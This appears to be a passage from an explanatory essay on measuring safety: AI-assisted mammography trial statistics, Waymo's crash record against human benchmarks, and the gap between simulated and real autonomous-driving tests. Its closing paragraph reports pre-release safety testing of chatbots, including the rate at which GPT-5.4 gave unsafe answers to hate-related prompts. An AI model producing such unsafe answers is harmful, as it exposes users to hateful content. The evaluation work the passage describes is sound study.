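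*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It counts *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.18.

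The trial aimed to show that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a preset margin, and it did. It is still unclear whether AI support is better on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as a finding, but an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that it was not statistically significant.

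The interval cancers also supply the missing part of the *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening correctly identified, was 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74% with standard reading and 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI support, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly received a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

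Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, rather than from the fall in cancers appearing later (interval cancers). If AI support had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be slow-growing tumours that standard reading would find at the next round, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

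Even after two years, interval cancers are an imperfect count of the cancers that screening missed. Some of these tumours developed after the screening, while a slow-growing tumour that the readers overlooked may not appear until the next round. Because of the delay, a developer may also have replaced the software before anyone knows how often the old version missed a cancer.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

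Waymo's taxis, which are in unsupervised service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, according to Waymo's public safety page. Over that distance, Waymo counts 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. The two underlying counts follow from these figures. If *E* is the number expected of human drivers and *k* is Waymo's own number,

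*E* − *k* = 55 and *k*/*E* = 1 − 0.9482 = 0.0518,

so *E* = 55 / 0.9482 = 58 and *k* = 3. The rates for individual cities agree with this, and imply one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco, and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

Three is a small number, so the true rate could differ a good deal from the observed one. The exact 95% Poisson interval runs from the mean μ at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance to the mean at which three or fewer would:

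1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.62

e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ = 8.77.

As shares of the human figure of 58, these are 1.1% and 15.1%. If the benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have between 85% and 99% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain the gap. Drivers who averaged 58 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about twice in 10²¹ attempts, so any serious doubt has to be about the counts or the benchmark.

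The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo's earlier figures, to December 2025, when the fleet had driven 170.7 million miles, also imply three serious crashes, against 38 expected. The next 100 million miles added 20 expected serious crashes and no recorded ones. At the earlier rate, the chance of recording none would be about one in five, but police reports are also most likely to be missing for the newest crashes.

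Figures are more stable for outcomes that occur more often. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected, and about 80 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 437 expected. Both are reductions of 82%. All these figures pool many software releases, so they are averages over the fleet's history.

### How the human benchmark is built

These trips were not randomly assigned to Waymo or to human drivers. The expected numbers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, and each step in preparing them affects the result.

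The first step in comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars adds two crashed vehicles to the human benchmark, because both cars' miles are in the total. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that compared its own crashed vehicles with the first figure would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it was.

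Waymo then restricts the human data to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. The reductions therefore apply to city streets. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas they studied were on freeways and interstates.

Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, and in effect divides the human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes because it has no estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, those human rates are too low and the true reductions are larger.

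Location matters even more. Suppose human drivers in a city have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If the fleet has 1.7 crashes per million miles, its rate is 6% higher than the human average but 50% lower than the adjusted figure. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each area into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there.

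The published comparison of Waymo with human drivers makes no equivalent adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reproduces later work by Waymo researchers that measured the effect in the company's main cities. People do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash two to six times as often per mile in those hours as they do on average. If Waymo drove a tenth of its miles in those hours, and the human crash rate in them were four times the average, a benchmark matched for time of day would be about 26% higher, so the published comparison would again understate Waymo's advantage.

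The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. That is right for estimating how street safety would change if Waymo's cars replaced average driving, but a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covers 25 million miles and uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

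### The insurers' study

To address the reporting problem, Teoh and colleagues left the human records unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported. They started from 1,692 federal reports by all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or were not really crashes, such as a car touched by a parking barrier. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

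Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, in 50 million miles of driving. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on judgement about which crashes to count. Counting all 372 crashes would give Waymo's driverless cars a crash rate per mile 83% higher than human drivers', while counting only the 25 clear cases would give a rate 88% lower. The study also counts the 39 "maybe" cases, to be conservative. The crash reports give some support to this coding, since signs of police involvement appeared in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

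IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars compared with human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that this confirms its own figure of 79% over 56.7 million miles. The agreement is good evidence that the result did not come from how Waymo selected and adjusted the data. It cannot reveal errors in the raw data, because both analyses use crashes that Waymo reported and miles that Waymo counted. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies are not required to disclose their driverless miles and do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

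The benchmarks have similar totals but differ greatly for one city. The table shows each benchmark's rate of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and Waymo's figure without its correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
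| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks are almost identical. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high as the insurers', even before correcting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo at that time drove mainly in the dense city. This probably explains much of why they found only 35% fewer crashes there. Waymo's benchmark is likely to be closer to the streets its cars used, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes depends on the location weighting much more than its results elsewhere do. Compared with the insurers' benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes in the same way, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% lower.

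Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, by 3% or 4% depending on rounding. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. The Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human one. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the company's own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

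The insurers' data contain three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict. The interval runs from 62% fewer than predicted to 3.7 times as many. Over its longer record, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

### Cars with nobody inside

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger or a charging station has nobody in it who can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, raised this objection in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in early 2026. As quoted in The Verge's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026), the group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers, and said that rear and passenger-side airbags often have nothing to trigger them in such cases. The objection applies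 to two of Waymo's main measures, injuries and airbag deployments.

Teoh and colleagues share part of this concern. In their data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty, which they call one reason for the lower rate of injury crashes. Of these empty cars, 25 were in crashes that hurt nobody, as were 18 of the 33 occupied ones. The other 21 were in crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, a rate 75% below the human rate for the same categories. If the empty cars had been in such crashes as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29, and the reduction would have been 66%. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but it suggests that empty cars account for a modest part of the difference.

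Waymo accepts that empty cars are part of the reason its injury count is low, but it replies that the count includes people outside its vehicle, whom an empty car can still injure. The pedestrian figures support this reply best, since the number of people inside the taxi hardly affects whether it injures someone on foot. Waymo counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected.

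Waymo disputes the campaigners' claim about airbags, saying that those in its cars fire whether or not anyone is inside. The disagreement has less effect on the results than it might seem. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own vehicle. If the campaigners were right that airbags never fire in an empty Waymo, and half of the relevant crashes involved empty cars, the true count would be twice the recorded one, and the reduction would still be about 91%.

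### Deaths

Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. In the insurers' data, human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A record of one or none would be clearly lower, but at the human rate two or fewer would occur by chance 6% of the time and three or fewer 15%. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, its cars would have had only about a 66% chance of being involved in one or none.

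Waymo's remaining crashes differ in kind from human drivers' crashes, so the large reduction in injuries is not conclusive. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183), compared with about 17% expected for human drivers over the same distance. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them. In the insurers' smaller sample of two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 injury or airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and likewise finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were almost always overly cautious ones, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

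Low-speed rear-end collisions are rarely fatal, which is a reason to expect deaths to fall at least as much as injuries. But a car stopped on a freeway can be hit at high speed, and the published comparison excludes freeways. Until the fleet has driven more miles, Waymo's argument that its cars reduce deaths relies partly on simulated reconstructions of human drivers' fatal crashes.

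## Simulated tests and how far they match reality

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation. How well the results predict the real car's behavior depends on how accurately the simulation models the road, the people, the sensors and the vehicle.

### One test, part by part

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple test in which a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses its path, hesitates, and walks on. Apollo 3.5, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, drives the car. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting out, how far he walks before hesitating, and how long he hesitates. A run is unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

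The *scenario* is the road, the weather and the starting positions. The team copied a real intersection at a Californian test site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, down to the cracks in the surface, but the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. A sharper turn changes how close the car passes to the pedestrian, which may change the test result.

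The only *other road user* is the pedestrian, who walks in a straight line at one metre per second and ignores the car. In one test case, F1, the simulated car came within 2.23 metres of the pedestrian, 0.27 metres too close. If the pedestrian had started half a second earlier or later, his position when the car arrived would have differed by half a metre, enough to reverse the result. Such timing errors are likely on a track, where staff started the pedestrian dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. A real person might also step back on seeing the car, but a simulated pedestrian who always stepped back would let careless software pass.

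A *sensor model* turns the simulated scene into camera images or laser readings. Some simulators skip this step and give the software everyone's true position. In the one collision on the track, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator that supplied true positions could not have reproduced that failure.

The model of *vehicle dynamics* turns steering and braking commands into motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the simulator for a small robot car made braking distances 12% too short. A full-sized car braking firmly from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so the same error would stop the simulated car about 1.7 metres early. The simulated robot car's turning circle was also 45% too tight to the left but only 14% too tight to the right, probably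 because the simulator had been calibrated on right turns.

The *software under test* can behave differently on a real vehicle's computer than in simulation, even when the code is identical. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, explain that simulators often assume fixed computing times, whereas on a real vehicle several programs share the same processors and some cycles run late. They argue that the rare long delays matter more than the average delay. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels another 2.8 metres if braking starts 200 milliseconds late.

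Timing can also make repeated runs differ. Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation five times and got five different paths, although the simulator itself was deterministic. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap started a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same position in a simulator with built-in randomness, and it hit an obstacle in 44 runs. At that rate, a single run would have a 95.6% chance of passing, and an engineer would need 67 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

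Finally, the result depends on the *pass criterion*, which here counts a run as unsafe if the pedestrian comes within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. The test car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side is 0.95 metres from the centre. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could therefore be 30 centimetres from the bumper or almost 1.5 metres from the door, and the rule treats both as unsafe. With a limit of 2.2 metres, F1 would have passed in simulation, although the car hit the dummy in one track run of F1.

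### Mixing real and simulated parts

In *log replay*, engineers feed the software a recording of a real drive, and the other road users repeat what they did that day. This needs no model of human behaviour, but the other road users can't react to what the software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the recorded car behind can drive into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

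Closed-loop simulation can let other road users respond to the car being tested. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used nuPlan, a public collection of driving scenes, to compare simulations in which other vehicles follow fixed paths with more computationally demanding ones in which they react. One measure was whether the car came within a second of a collision at an intersection. The correlation between the two kinds of simulation on this measure was only about 0.43, so the fixed-path test was a weak guide to which scenes would become dangerous once other drivers could react.

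Engineers can also replace parts of a simulation with real equipment. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the car's own computer or controller to simulated inputs, which can reveal timing faults. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives around an empty area while its software receives simulated images, so the test combines real tyres and brakes with a simulated pedestrian. *Mixed reality* adds a simulated pedestrian to the live camera picture.

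These names don't specify exactly which parts are real, so *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classifies six parts of each experiment separately: the scenario, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's position, the vehicle's motion and the control computer.

A *learned world model* replaces hand-written rules with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows each action, for example as the next few seconds of video. It can generate scenes that nobody programmed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator may come with stated assumptions under which it is valid, while a learned model's validity depends on its data and on how well it generalises. The paper warns that realistic images can hide errors in cause and effect.

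If the recordings contain thousands of drivers braking for children and almost none failing to brake, the network has little basis for predicting what happens when the tested software does not brake. It might show the child stepping back before the car arrives, and the engineers would see a convincing video of a safe outcome in the situation they wanted to test. If the same recordings also trained the driving software, the two networks may be unreliable in the same situations.

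### Fatal crashes with a different driver

A *counterfactual simulation* estimates how a real event would have gone if one thing had been different. In 2021 Waymo published such a study of fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where its taxis operated. The researchers reconstructed 72 crashes from the records and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software.

In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver whose actions had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe and left three unchanged. In those three, another vehicle struck the software's car from behind.

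The perfect score is less surprising given that many fatal crashes begin with a driver who is speeding, drunk or running a red light, and software that obeys the rules does not start such crashes. The 39 responses are a harder test, and their results depend more on the simulation's assumptions about the other driver.

The researchers have to infer the other driver's speed and path before the crash from physical evidence and witnesses. They must also decide what he would have done once the Waymo car behaved differently. The simplest assumption is that he would have continued exactly as before. For example, if he runs a red light at 80 km/h and the Waymo slows, reaching the crossing point half a second later than the original driver did, his car is already 11 metres further on and the two miss each other. But if he sees the Waymo and brakes, he also arrives later, and they may still collide.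 In other crashes his braking would help prevent the collision, so assuming he doesn't react does not consistently make the Waymo look better or worse.

Crash records also contain only the crashes that people had. Suppose the software would prevent 90% of the fatal crashes in an area but cause new ones, equal to 20% of the original number, in situations that human drivers handle easily. Deaths would fall by about 70%, but a study of past crashes would show a 90% reduction. Simulating ordinary traffic could reveal some of the new crashes, but it would need good models of many more people than the two in a reconstruction.

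### False alarms and false confidence

A simulated test can disagree with its real counterpart in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the system fails in simulation but works in reality, so engineers spend time on a fault that does not exist. *False confidence* occurs when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can leave a dangerous fault in vehicles on the road.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco built a track for a small car in a robotics laboratory, made a digital copy of it, and tested two driving programs on both. One program used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The other located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

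| Program and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either program, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

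On the hard course, a camera program that worked in reality failed in simulation, and a depth-sensor program that failed half the time in reality passed. Anyone choosing between them by the simulated results would have picked the wrong one. Maghsoumi and Fallah call this reversal a *performance flip* and think it usually happens because developers tune a program to quirks of the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth motion.

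The researchers traced the depth-sensor failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track. The original simulation had shown no failures because its sensor readings were too clean. Tests using a real car with simulated sensing matched reality only slightly better, with two failures in eight runs, in different places from the real ones. In the mixed-reality tests, the collisions happened at the same obstacle as on the real track.

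The samples are small. If simulation and reality had the same underlying failure rate, a split at least as uneven as five against zero in five runs each would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, zero against four in eight runs each about 8%, and zero against three in three runs each 10%. The perception explanation makes the second result more convincing than its numbers alone would. These results all come from a model car on an indoor track, and the errors may not be the same size in a full-size vehicle.

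Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with track tests of a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ. They simulated 1,294 versions of the hesitating-pedestrian test, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat on the track. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation. Across eight track runs of those two, five were unsafe, including one collision. The other five versions had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe too. In the remaining run, which was unsafe, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

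One error in 15 sounds reassuring, but the 95% interval for it runs from 0.2% to 32%. Even a small rate of false confidence matters when most tests pass. If the track rates held for all 1,294 tests, the share that were really unsafe would be

0.98 × 1/15 + 0.02 × 5/8 = 6.5% + 1.3% = 7.8%,

nearly four times the simulated share. More than four-fifths of the unsafe tests would be ones that had passed in simulation. This overstates the danger, because the researchers deliberately included three safe cases that were close to failing. Still, it shows why checking only the simulated failures on a track, which is the natural way to find bugs, leaves the more dangerous error unmeasured.

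Results on the track also varied from run to run. In one case that was safe in simulation, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five attempts. A single real run is therefore no more conclusive than a single simulated one. Real runs are also labour-intensive, as eight people took half a day to set up this experiment and another half a day to complete about 25 runs.

### What 235 studies measured

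Few studies compare verdicts this way. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues searched 4,195 publications for research on the reality gap in automated driving and classified the 235 studies that qualified. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap, for example by making images more realistic or modelling how laser sensors behave in rain. The table shows what the studies measured, and a study can appear in more than one row.

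| What the researchers compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, or what the software detected in it | 107 |
| Speed, path or other driving behaviour | 96 |
| Steering, braking and acceleration | 37 |
| Collisions, near misses or other safety outcomes | 34 |
| No stated measure | 23 |

Only 34 studies, or 14%, reported safety outcomes. Sixty-one used measures from at least two of the first four rows, and three used measures from all four. Even a study that covers all four may not show that an error in the images changed the driving and that this changed the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many studies had shown this. They also left out industrial reports and anything without verifiable peer review, so their counts describe publications rather than practice.

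A realistic image is weak evidence that a simulated test matches reality, because people and neural networks respond to different details. An obvious visual improvement may not affect how the car brakes, and an imperceptible change in texture may cause the network to miss an object. An image score also does not cover the rest of the test. If a simulated pedestrian behaves unrealistically, the test can give the wrong result even when the camera image is perfect.

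Similar paths are better evidence, but they can mislead too. The small-car experiment compared paths by their *Fréchet distance*, the length of the shortest leash that would let two walkers follow the two paths from start to finish without turning back. For the depth-sensor program on the hard course, the simulated path differed from the real one by 1.37 metres and the vehicle-in-the-loop path by 1.49 metres. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup was slightly worse by this measure, yet it reproduced some failures, while pure simulation had none. For the camera program on the easy course, the simulated path was off by half a metre and every verdict agreed. A deviation matters more beside an obstacle than on an empty stretch of road.

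Simulated and real tests can agree on almost every verdict even when the simulation misses every failure. If a real car fails 10 of 1,000 tests and the simulated car passes all 1,000, the verdicts agree 99% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish four counts: passes in both settings, failures in both, false alarms (failures only in simulation) and false confidence (passes only in simulation). They also ask for separate results for tests close to the pass mark, where a small error is most likely to reverse the verdict.

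Using several simulators only partly solves the problem. If two of them share a sensor model with less noise than real sensors produce, both can pass the same faulty software, and their agreement will look like confirmation that it works.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An imperfect simulator can help engineers estimate performance if they measure its errors. They run some tests both in simulation and in reality, and use the differences to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated tests.

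Suppose a robot attempts the same 100 tasks in reality and in simulation, and fails 14 in reality and 10 in simulation. In another 10,000 simulated tasks, it fails 9% of the time. The paired trials suggest that simulation understates the failure rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9% + 4% = 13%. This is lower than the 14% from the real trials alone because the 100 paired tasks were slightly harder in simulation than the other 10,000.

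Luo and colleagues use a more general version called a *control variate*. Let *F* be the real result of a test and *G* the simulated one, with *n* paired tests and *k* further tests in simulation only. The estimate of the average real result is

μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − β*G*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ β*G*′ⱼ.

Setting β to 1 gives the calculation above. A smaller β gives the simulator less influence, and the best value depends on how closely the two results vary together:

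β = [*k*/(*k* + *n*)] × Cov(*F*, *G*)/Var(*G*).

With this choice, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(*F*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The first factor is the variance from the real trials alone. If *k* is much larger than *n*, the second factor is close to 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Variance remaining, 1 − ρ² | Margin of error remaining | Real trials that 100 pairs are worth |
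|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 44% | 526 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 87% | 133 |

A simulator whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with real results saves only a quarter of the real trials, however many simulations the engineers run. A high correlation is hard to achieve when each test result is either pass or fail. If a system fails 1% of its tests in both settings, a correlation of 0.9 means that the simulator reproduces about nine out of ten real failures, and that about nine out of ten simulated failures also occur in reality.

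The method depends on the pairs being a fair sample of the tests. If engineers choose the most interesting cases for the track, as Fremont and colleagues sensibly did when looking for faults, the measured error may be wrong for the rest. The simulator must also be able to start from the same situation as the real trial. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), which applies the technique to training robots rather than testing them, creates pairs by resetting the simulator to a recorded real state and repeating the action.

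### Results with cars and robots

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, tried the method on a real self-driving car. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from the car's own recordings. They had both real and simulated results for 138 events at intersections, and only simulated results for another 781. Using the simulations reduced the variance of their estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 events.

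The correlation in that experiment was 0.995, so more accurate simulation could hardly have improved the result. The remaining variance came mostly from the limited number of simulations. With *k* = 781 and *n* = 138, the factor *k*/(*k* + *n*) is 0.85, so even a perfect simulator would have left 15% of the variance. The high correlation partly reflects the choice of measure. In a scene rebuilt from a recording, the positions of the other vehicles largely determine how close the nearest one comes, whereas predicting which of a thousand scenes will end in a crash is much harder.

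The result was very different for a four-legged robot. The researchers commanded it to walk at various speeds and measured how far its actual speed deviated from the command. They ran 200 paired trials and 400 more in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the team could no longer use those 50 pairs in the estimate, and the variance was just 6% lower than without any simulation.

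*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to robot arms that handle objects. Researchers often judge such robots on only 20 to 40 real trials. With so few trials, confidence intervals based on large-sample approximations can be misleading, so the team used a method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but the team also describes a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce it at all.

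### When the real trials contain no failures

The correction doesn't work for failures too rare to appear in the paired trials. If the real system passes every trial, say a hundred of them, each *F*ᵢ is zero, so the estimated variance of *F* and its estimated covariance with *G* are zero too. The formula then sets β to zero, so the simulations have no effect on the estimate. The result is a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, as if the trials had proved that the system never fails.

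Fixing β at 1 does not solve the problem. If the simulated system failed in three of the 100 paired tests and in 2% of the others, the corrected failure rate would be 2% − 3% = −1%. Methods like the one Badithela and colleagues use avoid false certainty, but they cannot supply the missing information, as one can see by splitting the failure rate in two:

P(real failure) = P(real failure and simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass).

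Suppose the system passes 300 real trials and fails only 0.1% of a very large number of simulated ones. The first term cannot exceed 0.1%. The second term is the rate of false confidence, and the only direct evidence about it is the 300 pairs of real and simulated trials, none of which contained a real failure. By the rule of three, this rate could be as high as 3/300 = 1%. The 300 real trials give the same 1% bound on their own, so the simulations have not improved it.

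Engineers who want to rely on simulated tests need reason to believe that the simulator rarely misses a real failure. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about when simulated and real results agree, and present it as a first step towards statistically sound claims. Checking the simulator directly against real failures takes many real trials. If a system fails once in 1,000 tests, seeing ten failures takes about 10,000 trials, which are enough to give a usable estimate of the failure rate without the simulator.

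Engineers can instead compare a measure that varies from trial to trial, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian. The correction then works, but they have to show that the measure predicts the outcome they care about, as they would when counting crashes in place of deaths. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates average performance, and that safety also depends on rare extremes. Estimating those extremes directly requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

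### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let a manufacturer submit simulated results if it can show that its simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer must address five properties: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's operational design domain.

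The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which runs the main international forum for vehicle rules, has published guidelines on testing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend that manufacturers compare virtual and physical tests and justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios they compared. The guidelines do not bind manufacturers by themselves.

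Neither approach reduces credibility to a single number. That would be hard to do, because a simulator may be accurate enough to compare two braking systems on a dry road but useless for estimating how often a camera misses a pedestrian at night. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn the general requirements into measurable limits for each kind of claim, stating how much error is acceptable and which physical tests would reveal it.

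Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, already accepts virtual tests under a narrower procedure. It checks the simulation model against physical tests but lets the simulated car have idealised perception. That is reasonable for measuring how well a car brakes or steers once it has detected a hazard. However, a test with idealised perception cannot reveal perception faults like those that made the small depth-sensor car fail half its real runs. Those failures disappeared when the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions.

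## Replaying real conversations to test language models before release

Most safety tests of chatbots use prompts written or selected because they are likely to provoke a bad answer. OpenAI takes one such set, called Challenging Prompts, from real conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of the prompts about hate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, puts the model's rate of such answers in ordinary ChatGPT use at about 0.04% of replies (39 per 100,000).

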